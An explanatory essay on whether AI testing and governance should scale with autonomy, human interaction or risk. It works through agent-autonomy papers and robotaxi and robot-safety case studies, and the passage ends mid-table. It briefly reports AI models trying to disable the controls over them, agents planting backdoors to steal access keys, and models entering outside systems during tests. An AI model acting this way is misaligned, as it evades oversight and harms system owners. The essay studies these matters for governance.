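# Should AI testing and governance scale with autonomy or with direct human interaction?

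## Three answers to the question of which AI systems need the most testing

Developers and regulators test artificial intelligence (AI) systems to learn how they behave, and attach duties to them so that someone is accountable for the results. They cannot examine every system equally closely. A surgical robot deserves more effort than a spam filter, but people disagree about which property of a system should decide how much effort it gets. One answer is autonomy, the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving them. Another is directness of interaction, the degree to which a system deals with a person, by conversation or physical contact, without another person in between. A third is risk-based assessment, which sets requirements by the likelihood and severity of harm in a given use and industry.

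Two examples show how much these answers can differ. A software company leaves an AI agent (an AI system that plans and takes several steps towards a goal, using software tools) running overnight. The agent reads the company's code, rewrites parts of it, runs the tests and starts again when they fail. It has no users, and nobody looks at its work until morning. Someone else spends the same night talking to a companion chatbot, a conversational AI able to meet social or emotional needs and sustain a relationship over time. This chatbot can only reply, and cannot browse the web, send an email or spend money.

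A regulator who ranks systems by autonomy will test the coding agent more than the chatbot, and one who ranks them by direct human interaction will do the reverse. A regulator who ranks by risk would first want to know whether the code runs a hobby website or an infusion pump, and whether the person talking to the chatbot is a contented adult or a fifteen-year-old in distress.

Autonomy is different from capability, though the two are easy to confuse. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let it run without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. That difference does not require a more capable model, because users decide whether to turn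 approvals off.

Testing and governance also need to be considered separately, because a property of an AI system can justify one much more strongly than the other. Testing means gathering evidence about how a system behaves, before or after release. Governance means the duties around the system: permission, audit, human oversight, incident reporting and liability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes governance a separate function in its framework for managing AI risk, covering matters such as leadership, documentation and accountability. If nobody will be watching an agent at night, there is more reason to test it hard before release. If a harm takes months of conversation to develop, a short test before release will probably miss it, so duties to report what happens afterwards matter more.

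### The case for autonomy

The argument is mostly that people have less time to catch an agent's mistake than a chatbot's. A person still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice and may think better of it, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have deleted the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a global assessment by researchers and policy advisers, says agents carry heightened risks because people find it harder to intervene before a failure does damage. Yoshua Bengio, one of the report's chairs, contrasted chatbots with agents that work alone for hours or days, saying, "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight" (*When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

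*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a slightly different emphasis. It stresses that agents can act on their environment and on the systems they connect to. That concerns an agent's action-space, the range of actions it is able and permitted to take, at least as much as who approves those actions. An unattended agent can still have a small action-space if, for example, it has read-only access and so cannot delete anything.

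Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give a much more detailed version of the argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They sort agents into five levels by what the AI model controls. At the first level, the model controls nothing and a program prints its output. At the second, the model picks between branches a programmer wrote; at the third, it chooses a tool and its inputs; at the fourth, it decides which step to take next and when to stop; at the fifth, it writes and runs new code. The researchers identified 14 values at stake in statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, then judged how each is affected as the level rises. They found that privacy, safety and security are at greater risk. For example, an agent with access to someone's phone conversations and social media accounts can publish intimate information without anyone's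 consent. For five values, including efficiency, they see both gains and risks. They conclude that risks to people rise with autonomy and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible, though it rests on reasoning about products and literature rather than on counts of harm. If risk rises steadily with autonomy, testing should probably rise too, but a steady rise doesn't show where to draw a line. The second half, a ban on the top level, is therefore justified only if risk jumps there or full autonomy has no benefit. Mitchell and colleagues argue for both. On the lower four levels, developers control what code an agent can reach, so they can block, for example, its communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open breaches they did not foresee. This seems right, and it is the best part of the argument. Their claim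 that full autonomy has no clear benefit is weaker, because it is hard to reconcile with their own list of values on which more autonomy can help.

Their definition of a fully autonomous agent is also inconsistent. The table of levels requires only that the agent create and run new code, while the introduction adds that it must do so "beyond predefined constraints". The overnight coding agent meets the table's definition, but it fails the introduction's if the company confines it to a sealed test environment. Under the table's definition, the ban would cover a very ordinary product, since software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. The introduction's definition makes the ban far easier to defend, but inspection should then focus on the constraints.

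Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reach a similar conclusion with a different scale. On their first level a system pursues objectives that people set. On the second it adapts to changes in its environment, and on the third it develops objectives of its own. Full autonomy means the third level without responsible human oversight. By this standard the coding agent is not fully autonomous however many nights it runs, as long as it sticks to the goal the company gave it. So two papers with nearly the same title can classify the same machine differently, which is awkward for anyone hoping to write autonomy into a rule. (Carmakers at least have agreed levels of driving automation.)

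Adewumi and colleagues give 12 arguments, ranging from job losses to experiments in which leading models, strongly nudged towards a goal, tried to disable the controls over them. They also answer six objections, including that developers already take precautions. They reply that precautions guarantee nothing, even though more than 100 outside experts probed OpenAI's GPT-4o for weaknesses before release. But prohibition is easy to argue for here partly because they define the systems in question as lacking responsible oversight, and few people will defend such a system. Their arguments therefore amount to a case for oversight, and they say they do not oppose autonomous AI as such.

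Some of their material even supports the rival answers. They hold that lethal autonomous weapons at level two, without responsible oversight, are already enough to threaten humanity's existence, which makes the use matter more than the level. They mention teenage suicides under "blind trust", and that harm came from people relying on a system. They also leave developers and others in each field to design oversight for each use.

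### The case for directness

No paper comparable to these two argues for directness. The view appears mainly in laws, such as those on companion chatbots, and seldom as a general argument that testing should increase with human contact. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) comes closest to a general statement. It says that priorities may differ between systems that interact directly with people and systems that do not. A system that interacts only with other computers and was trained on non-sensitive data may initially get lower priority. NIST then withdraws much of this by adding that systems that never interact with people can still affect them indirectly and have downstream consequences for safety or society. On this view, the people who matter are affected persons, meaning anyone whose interests a system's output changes, whether or not they interact with the system.

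A better argument for directness comes from research on testing. Most safety tests give a model one prompt and grade one reply. *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways harm can get past such a test. In the first, each reply looks benign and the harm comes from repetition. For example, it isn't alarming for a chatbot to tell a user once how much it enjoyed their talk, but it may be if the chatbot does so every night to someone who has stopped seeing friends. In the second, the troubling behaviour appears only after several turns. Models' expressions of selfhood, emotion or relationship, for instance, occur disproportionately later in a conversation.

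Grading the text is also limited because a tester can label a reply as warm but must study the user to learn whether the warmth fostered dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want tests that use realistic conversations and measure effects on people's beliefs, decisions and moods. Logs of real chats are realistic but mostly private, and controlled experiments are expensive and feel artificial. However, once experiments have tied a pattern of model behaviour to an effect on people, testers can look for that pattern with a cheap automated test.

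This argument is convincing about the *kind* of test a companion chatbot needs, but less so about the amount. A chatbot that gives out a shop's opening hours deals with people just as directly, and hardly anyone would study its users for months. The argument depends on sustained contact and emotional reliance, and how directly a system deals with people is only a partial measure of these.

Evidence from practitioners is limited. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, report on a UK workshop with 13 participants, four of them from regulatory bodies. The paper deliberately sets autonomy aside to focus on relationships between people and AI. Participants worried about companies harvesting emotional data, users handing over their decisions, and a decline in social skills. Pi and colleagues add that assessments at fixed intervals are poorly suited to these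 risks because they emerge gradually. Participants disagreed little, which Pi and colleagues attribute partly to the fact that most of them worked on AI safety or critical theory and few were building AI tools. The workshop did not set out to compare these risks with those of unattended systems, so it cannot show which should take priority.

### The case for risk in use

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how severe its consequences would be. It would give the most urgent attention to the AI systems that an organisation judges riskiest in a given context of use. This principle is hard to dispute. Autonomy and direct human interaction presumably matter because they make harm more likely or more severe.

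The risk-based view is hard to apply. NIST acknowledges that there are no agreed, reliable measures of AI risk across different uses, and that laboratory results may not hold in the real world. Its framework, which it is now revising, also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Regulators need to be able to observe whatever property triggers a rule. Anyone can see whether a system talks to people, and a developer can usually say whether a person approves its actions. So even someone who accepts the risk-based view has to ask whether autonomy or direct human interaction is a good enough proxy for risk, which nobody can measure well in advance.

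Anthropic's study partly tests whether more autonomous agents are riskier. The company had its own model, Claude, score 998,481 actions by agents running on its models from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A rule that based testing on autonomy across all uses would therefore give the reminder agents priority over the medical records agents. But actions that planted hidden backdoors to steal access keys scored high on both autonomy (8.0) and risk (6.0), though Anthropic believes many such cases were tests.

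These figures warrant some caution because they come from one company's customers, an AI model did the scoring, and Anthropic picked out the quoted groups as extremes. Users may also grant autonomy only for work where mistakes would do little harm, and this selection effect would make autonomy look harmless in the data.

### An illustrative model of expected harm

Some arithmetic helps to show how autonomy can matter a great deal within one use and still be a poor guide across uses. The following formula is an illustration and does not describe any real system:

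**Expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × s**

Here *N* is the number of actions, *p* the share that are errors, *c* the share of errors that someone catches in time, and *s* the harm from each uncaught error. Autonomy mainly affects *c*, and what the system is used for mainly affects *s*.

Suppose an unsupervised system takes 10,000 actions, errs once in a thousand, and each error costs $10. Nobody catches its errors, so *c* is zero and expected harm is 10,000 × 0.001 × 1 × $10, or $100. A supervised system takes only 100 actions, but errs once in a hundred, and each uncaught error costs $50,000. If its supervisor catches 80% of errors, expected harm is 100 × 0.01 × 0.2 × $50,000, or $10,000, which is a hundred times as much. The supervisor would have to catch 99.8% of errors to reduce expected harm to $100.

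If the use stays the same but the supervisor is removed, so that *c* falls from 0.95 to 0, the uncaught share rises from 5% to 100% and expected harm increases 20-fold. The increase could be larger, because a system that does not wait for approval can also take more actions. If it takes 100 times as many, expected harm increases 2,000-fold.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a similar formula, also purely conceptual. They multiply the probability of failure, the value at risk, the scope of what a system may change without a human, and the number of further steps that a failure sets off before someone notices. They conclude that an organisation can reduce expected harm without making the model more accurate, by narrowing its authority and adding points where people can observe it.

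However, a system's level of autonomy is not enough to estimate *c*, because the quality of human oversight varies widely. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person monitor a system and correct or stop it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which acts before or during operation to prevent failures, from oversight in a narrower sense, which works after the fact or at the level of policy. They warn that in some "human in the loop" arrangements, a person only ticks a box in what is really an automated process. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, also weakens oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that overseers can miss errors and introduce new ones, and that bad design can leave them responsible for preventing harm but without the power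 to do so. In the formula, a reviewer who is supposed to catch 95% of errors but catches only half lets through ten times as much harm, even though the system's official level of autonomy is unchanged.

Conversely, someone may still be watching when an agent acts without approval. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one, but Anthropic found that they interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

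The model leaves out several things, which do not all favour the same answer. One is that errors may be correlated. If the unsupervised system's errors are independent, it makes about ten on a typical run, at a cost of about $100. If it instead works perfectly on 999 runs and gets all 10,000 actions wrong on the thousandth, the average cost per run is still $100, but the bad run costs $100,000. Software that repeats one fault at speed is more like the second case, so autonomy carries a risk that the average does not show.

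Averaging harm in dollars also handles irreversible harm poorly. It puts a death or a permanent loss on the same scale as a refund, even though a mistake that nobody can undo has to be caught before it happens. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but even that share can matter when the number of actions is very large.

The most awkward problem is that the formula counts errors, and a conversation can do harm without containing one. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this kind of harm. If every reply from the companion chatbot would pass inspection, *p* is zero and so is expected harm, even if the user has been harmed. A regulator who used such a formula would rank the chatbot last because the formula leaves out harm that occurs without errors. Treating a whole relationship as the unit and counting bad outcomes for users could fix this, but it would require studying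 the users.

The cases ahead differ widely in both autonomy and direct human interaction. Their placements in this table are rough. The table omits the EU AI Act because the Act covers almost every kind of AI system.

| Case | Autonomy | Directness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Low to high, depending on the level of automation | High: passengers and other road users |
| Industrial robots | Mostly low: programmed motions | High where people share the workspace |
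| Companion chatbots | Low | High: conversation |
| Medical AI | Mostly low: a clinician usually decides | Low when it advises clinicians, high when it advises patients |
| Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automated welfare debts | High | Low: notices, without conversation |
| Knight Capital's share-trading software | High | None |
| AI agents | Medium to high | Varies with the task |
| AI models that entered outside companies' systems during tests in 2026 | High | Little or none |

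## Self-driving cars: rules that follow the level of automation

Unlike developers of AI agents, carmakers and regulators already share a single scale of autonomy. SAE International, an engineering society, launched it in 2014. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a US public education campaign, describes it as the industry's standard language. The table below shows, for each level, who drives, who watches the road and who takes over when the system cannot cope. It draws on *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

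| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person | The person | The person is already driving |
| 1 | The person, with help with either steering or speed | The person | The person |
| 2 | The person, while the system handles both steering and speed | The person, constantly | The person, immediately |
| 3 | The system, in set conditions | The system | The person, when the system asks |
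| 4 | The system, in set areas or conditions | The system | The system, by bringing the car to a safe stop |
| 5 | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system | The system |

For regulators, the big step is from Level 2 to Level 3, although a passenger might not notice it. On a motorway, a car at either level may do no more than keep its lane and its distance, but at Level 3 the job of watching the road moves from the person to the system. At Level 2 the person still counts as the driver, even with hands and feet off the controls. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems because systems at these levels perform the complete driving task.

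A level therefore describes what the person has to do, and is a poor measure of how well the car drives. A company can put very capable software in a car and keep it at Level 2 by telling customers to supervise it at all times, as Tesla does with the system it sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Users decide how much to supervise a coding agent, but the manufacturer decides this for a car, and its choice also determines which rules apply.

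### What the rules require at each level

California has the most detailed rules in the US. A manufacturer needs a permit to test an autonomous vehicle on public roads and another to deploy it. Under the rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026, companies must test with a safety driver in the car and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the minimum distance for each test phase as 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles. Companies must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

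Although these rules are built on levels of automation, they also take severity and use into account. A heavy truck has to cover ten times the test distance of a lighter vehicle, presumably because it can do far more damage. Robotaxi companies also face separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

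None of these requirements applies to Level 2 cars, because California's legal definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes cars that need a person's active control or monitoring. Manufacturers can therefore sell them without a permit, a safety case or minimum test miles. Federal law adds little before sale. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no standard sets how well a Level 2 system must steer or keep the driver's attention. The gap between levels is narrower after sale, because NHTSA can order recalls at any level and since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automation at Level 2 or higher.

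Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 draws nearly the same line without using the SAE levels. A vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to stepping in immediately. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can do this safely and legally, and ministers must set safety principles that aim at least for the standard of careful and competent human drivers. A company is then responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences while the system is in control. The Act also bans marketing that could lead people to think a driver assistance system can drive itself, one of the few measures aimed at how Level 2 cars go wrong.

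European countries and Japan apply UN rules, under which authorities approve vehicle types before sale. Level 2 gets more attention under these rules than in the US. UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers Level 2 and requires the car to check that the driver is engaged and to give escalating warnings if not. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation for automated driving, which relies on an audited safety case, physical tests and monitoring in service.

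US federal policy in 2026 has addressed both the equipment in automated cars and their behavior on the road. In June the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In October NHTSA proposed equipment rules for vehicles that have only automated driving, as Carter (2026) reported in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*. The government is also developing requirements for how these cars drive, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July. According to the Office of Management and Budget's rulemaking agenda, NHTSA would first seek comment on how to assess automated driving with objective and repeatable tests, so a federal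 driving test for driverless cars is still some way off.

### How many test miles would be enough?

An obvious way to test a driverless car is to drive it a long way and count the deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the car would have to drive.

Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile, so that *F* is 0.0000000109 for human drivers, and let *R* = 1 − *F* be the chance of getting through the mile without one. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. A car that is exactly as deadly as the benchmark could still have a long lucky run. To be 95% confident that a car does better, a tester needs a run so long that a benchmark car would manage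 it only 5% of the time:

**Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(R)**

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when *F* is this small, ln(*R*) is almost exactly −*F*. So *n* is about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same method gives about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a test with an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Safer cars take longer to test because deaths are rarer.

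*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an SAE paper, objects that estimates in the billions of miles use a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection does not apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from a different formula. It is also weak against RAND's larger estimates, because even the lowest one for showing a 20% improvement, 5 billion miles, implies about 43 deaths, enough for the approximation to work tolerably well. The required mileage also depends on the benchmark death rate. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives the 2024 US rate as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which would cut the 275 million figure to about 250 million.

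California's 50,000-mile minimum is about 1/5,500 of the death-free distance and far less than even the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show that a car matches the human rate of reported crashes. Testing over so few miles can reveal a very bad system but cannot show that a system is good, so the evidence for safety has to come mostly from the safety case.

Regulators therefore turn to other evidence. Developers can use simulation to test the software in a rare situation thousands of times, but the results are only as accurate as the simulator's model of the road. Releasing cars in stages, in a few places and at restricted speeds, limits the harm they can do while they accumulate miles. Monitoring them after release provides evidence that developers could not have gathered beforehand. Kalra and Paddock recommended all three, along with regulations designed to change as the evidence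 came in.

By June 2026, cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the calculation, but they drove those miles on public streets after release. The zero-death formula also no longer applies, because Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles.

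### Tesla Autopilot and the problem of supervision

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles stopped at the roadside, and reviewed 956 crashes before closing the case in April 2024. Twenty-nine people died in those crashes, though in some another vehicle hit the Tesla. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle when an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people and injured 49.

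NHTSA did not have detailed data on every crash. Among those it could assess, it found 59 in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, including 19 in which it was visible for ten seconds or more. Most drivers braked or steered late or not at all. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for the amount of driving it allowed. In December 2023, Tesla recalled just over two million vehicles in the US to add more warnings through a software update. NHTSA opened a second inquiry four months later because cars with the update had also crashed.

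These are counts, not rates, so they cannot show whether a Tesla crashes more often per mile with Autopilot than without it, but they do show a particular way of failing. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by US insurers, gives two reasons for this failure: supervising is monotonous, which tires people's attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much. Clinicians who check an AI system's suggestions have a similar problem with automation bias.

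Taking over is also slow. A driver who has stopped paying attention must notice the problem, understand it, and then steer or brake. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers more than 500 feet in five seconds. UN Regulation 157 normally gives a Level 3 driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop itself. A Level 2 driver may get no warning, because the system cannot warn about a hazard it has failed to detect, such as a parked fire engine.

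So supervised automation can be more dangerous than its level suggests, and improving the system may even increase the harm. In the earlier formula, expected harm depends on how often the system makes errors (*p*) and the share of those errors that someone catches (*c*). Suppose, using invented numbers, that an update halves the number of errors, but drivers relax and catch 95% of them instead of 99%. The uncaught share rises from 1% to 5%, so expected harm is two and a half times what it was. Testing the software alone would miss this increase. Level 2 tests should therefore cover the car and its driver together, including what the driver does after an uneventful hour.

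In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in much the same way. US accident investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. The car counted as Level 4 because Uber was designing it for that level, but that night it relied on the operator's supervision, which is closer to Level 2.

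### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo's cars drive without human supervision, and on the evidence so far they crash much less than people do. In its own comparison, which runs to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. It also reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 82% fewer in which any airbag deployed. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers.

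The human-driver benchmark comes from police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the benchmark's injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for IIHS, found a similar pattern in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Crash reports for driverless cars include scrapes that ordinary drivers would not mention, so the researchers read the description of each incident and counted only those for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% below the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes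 in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study: the judgements about police reports are subjective, the mileage comes from Waymo, and the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. An older criticism, made by a former NHTSA safety adviser in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, was that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues instead found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into human-driven ones, although with only 13 such crashes the difference could be chance.

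Level 4 cars have a better safety record than human drivers, so more autonomy does not always mean more harm. However, driverless cars may look safe partly because their makers tested them more thoroughly. Waymo prepares a safety case before each release and had to pass through California's permit stages, while Level 2 cars go on sale without such steps. On this view, the good record results from strict rules at Level 4, and it would be a mistake to relax those rules because of it.

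The existing data cannot settle this, because nearly all of it comes from heavily tested Level 4 cars and lightly tested Level 2 cars. Researchers could compare crashes per mile on the same roads for several Level 4 fleets that companies released after very different amounts of testing. If the lightly tested fleets did as well as Waymo's, Waymo's safety would be due mostly to the technology. If they did clearly worse, a good part of it would be due to testing, though companies also differ in their sensors and engineers. Researchers could also put some Level 2 systems and their drivers through demanding tests before sale and compare them with the rest.

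Such comparisons require mileage data, and only Waymo has published enough. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample that were serious enough to report, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate without its mileage. California's new rules require companies to report miles travelled, which should help.

### Cruise and governance after release

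Cruise had the permits it needed to carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver. On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw the victim into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

Pulling over after a collision is normally the safe thing to do, and it would have looked like a strength in most tests. A few tens of thousands of test miles would almost certainly not have included a person trapped under the car. The important factors were how quickly regulators learned of the failure and what they could do about it. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024 Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal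 investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

The suspension worked because the DMV had issued a permit that it could suspend. The 2026 rules also let it impose narrower restrictions, including limits on a company's fleet size, locations and speed, or on the weather it may drive in. The DMV has since barred Waymo from state freeways, after three of its cars drove into closed construction zones and another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then filed two recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, and said that the closed-lane problem had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

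Crash statistics can miss failures that don't cause a collision. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles after Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The company had issued a software fix a year earlier, but most of the reported incidents came after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so its crash rate per mile would not reflect these violations. NHTSA has also told developers to stop their cars from obstructing police, fire engines and ambulances (Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*), and a robotaxi's crash record would not include harm to a patient whose ambulance it delayed.

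Software faults can also affect many cars at once, whereas human drivers seldom make the same mistake in the same place at the same time. The former NHTSA adviser describes a driver stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had all lost contact with their operations centre.

### People who never chose to deal with the car

Herzberg and the pedestrian in San Francisco were affected by automated driving without having chosen it. Someone crossing the road cannot opt out, as a passenger can by turning down a robotaxi or a Tesla owner can by leaving Autopilot off. Knowing how directly a person interacts with a car does not help a regulator much here, because a pedestrian is just as exposed to a Level 2 car as to a Level 4 one.

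Overall injury figures can also make driverless cars look safer for pedestrians than they are. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to hurt, but an empty car is just as dangerous to the person it hits. Pedestrians and cyclists therefore need separate figures, which are less certain than the totals.

Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. Teoh and colleagues had data on only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, and found no clear improvement for either group. They estimated that self-driving cars did slightly worse than human drivers on cyclist crashes, with a very wide margin of error.

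Waymo has more than five times the mileage, but part of the difference comes from the benchmarks. Its cyclist figures imply that human drivers would injure cyclists in about 0.24 crashes per million miles, nearly five times the rate of police-reported cyclist crashes that Teoh and colleagues used. Waymo's adjustment for dense districts is reasonable, because its cars drive where many people cycle, but the size of the benefit to cyclists then depends heavily on how the company models human drivers.

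## Industrial robots: rules that follow contact with people

A factory can decide who gets near a robot, while a car shares the road with whoever is there. The safety rules for industrial robots rely heavily on that control. A large arm can weld car bodies at full speed all night with nobody watching, as long as a fence keeps people out. A much smaller arm that works beside someone must keep its distance or limit how hard it pushes.

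The fenced arm repeats programmed motions, so it is not very autonomous, but it runs for hours without supervision. Running unsupervised brings few extra requirements because an error behind the fence usually only damages a part or breaks a tool. In the earlier formula, the fence reduces the harm each error does (*s*), but it does not reduce the number of errors (*p*) or help anyone catch them (*c*).

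*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* compares three ways of automating one job, fastening collars on an aircraft fuselage. The first puts the robot behind a fence, the second uses fixed sensors to keep it apart from workers, and the third gives an autonomous robot a safety zone that changes as it works. Each arrangement needs its own risk assessment, even though the job is the same.

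### Fences and the people who go inside them

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 covers the robot alone, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the fence. The split makes sense because even a gentle arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife. The 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. ISO explained in that specification that robot installations had traditionally kept operators out while the robot was active.

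*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the machine to stop when someone opens a gate in such a fence. If someone could reach the machine before it stops, a lock must also hold the gate shut until the danger has passed. Testing a fenced robot therefore largely means testing the gate and timing how long the arm takes to stop.

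Fences protect people less well when someone has a reason to be inside. In 2015, a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Germany fatally crushed a contractor who was helping to install it inside its safety cage. For work with a guard open, the Machinery Regulation normally requires the machine to disable its other operating modes and to make dangerous movements only while the operator holds down a control. These requirements apply because a person is within reach, even though the robot and its software are the same. The Volkswagen death is consistent with that reasoning, but one accident doesn't show how often fenced robots hurt people compared with collaborative ones.

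### Keeping the robot at a distance

One way to do without a fence is speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can touch a moving part. The protective separation distance is the closest a person may get before the robot must begin to stop. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

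**Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr**

*Sh* is how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. *Sr* is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and *Ss* is its braking distance. *C* allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Zd* and *Zr* allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot is moving towards the person at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop, and travels 0.15 metres while braking. The last three terms of the formula come to 0.2 metres. The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.64 metres, before the robot stops, and the robot covers 1 × 0.1, or 0.1 metres, before it starts braking. The total is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2, or 1.09 metres.

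The table below repeats the calculation for a slower and a faster robot, assuming that each brakes equally hard. All distances are in metres.

| Robot speed | Person's approach | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | Margins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 1 m/s | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.09 |
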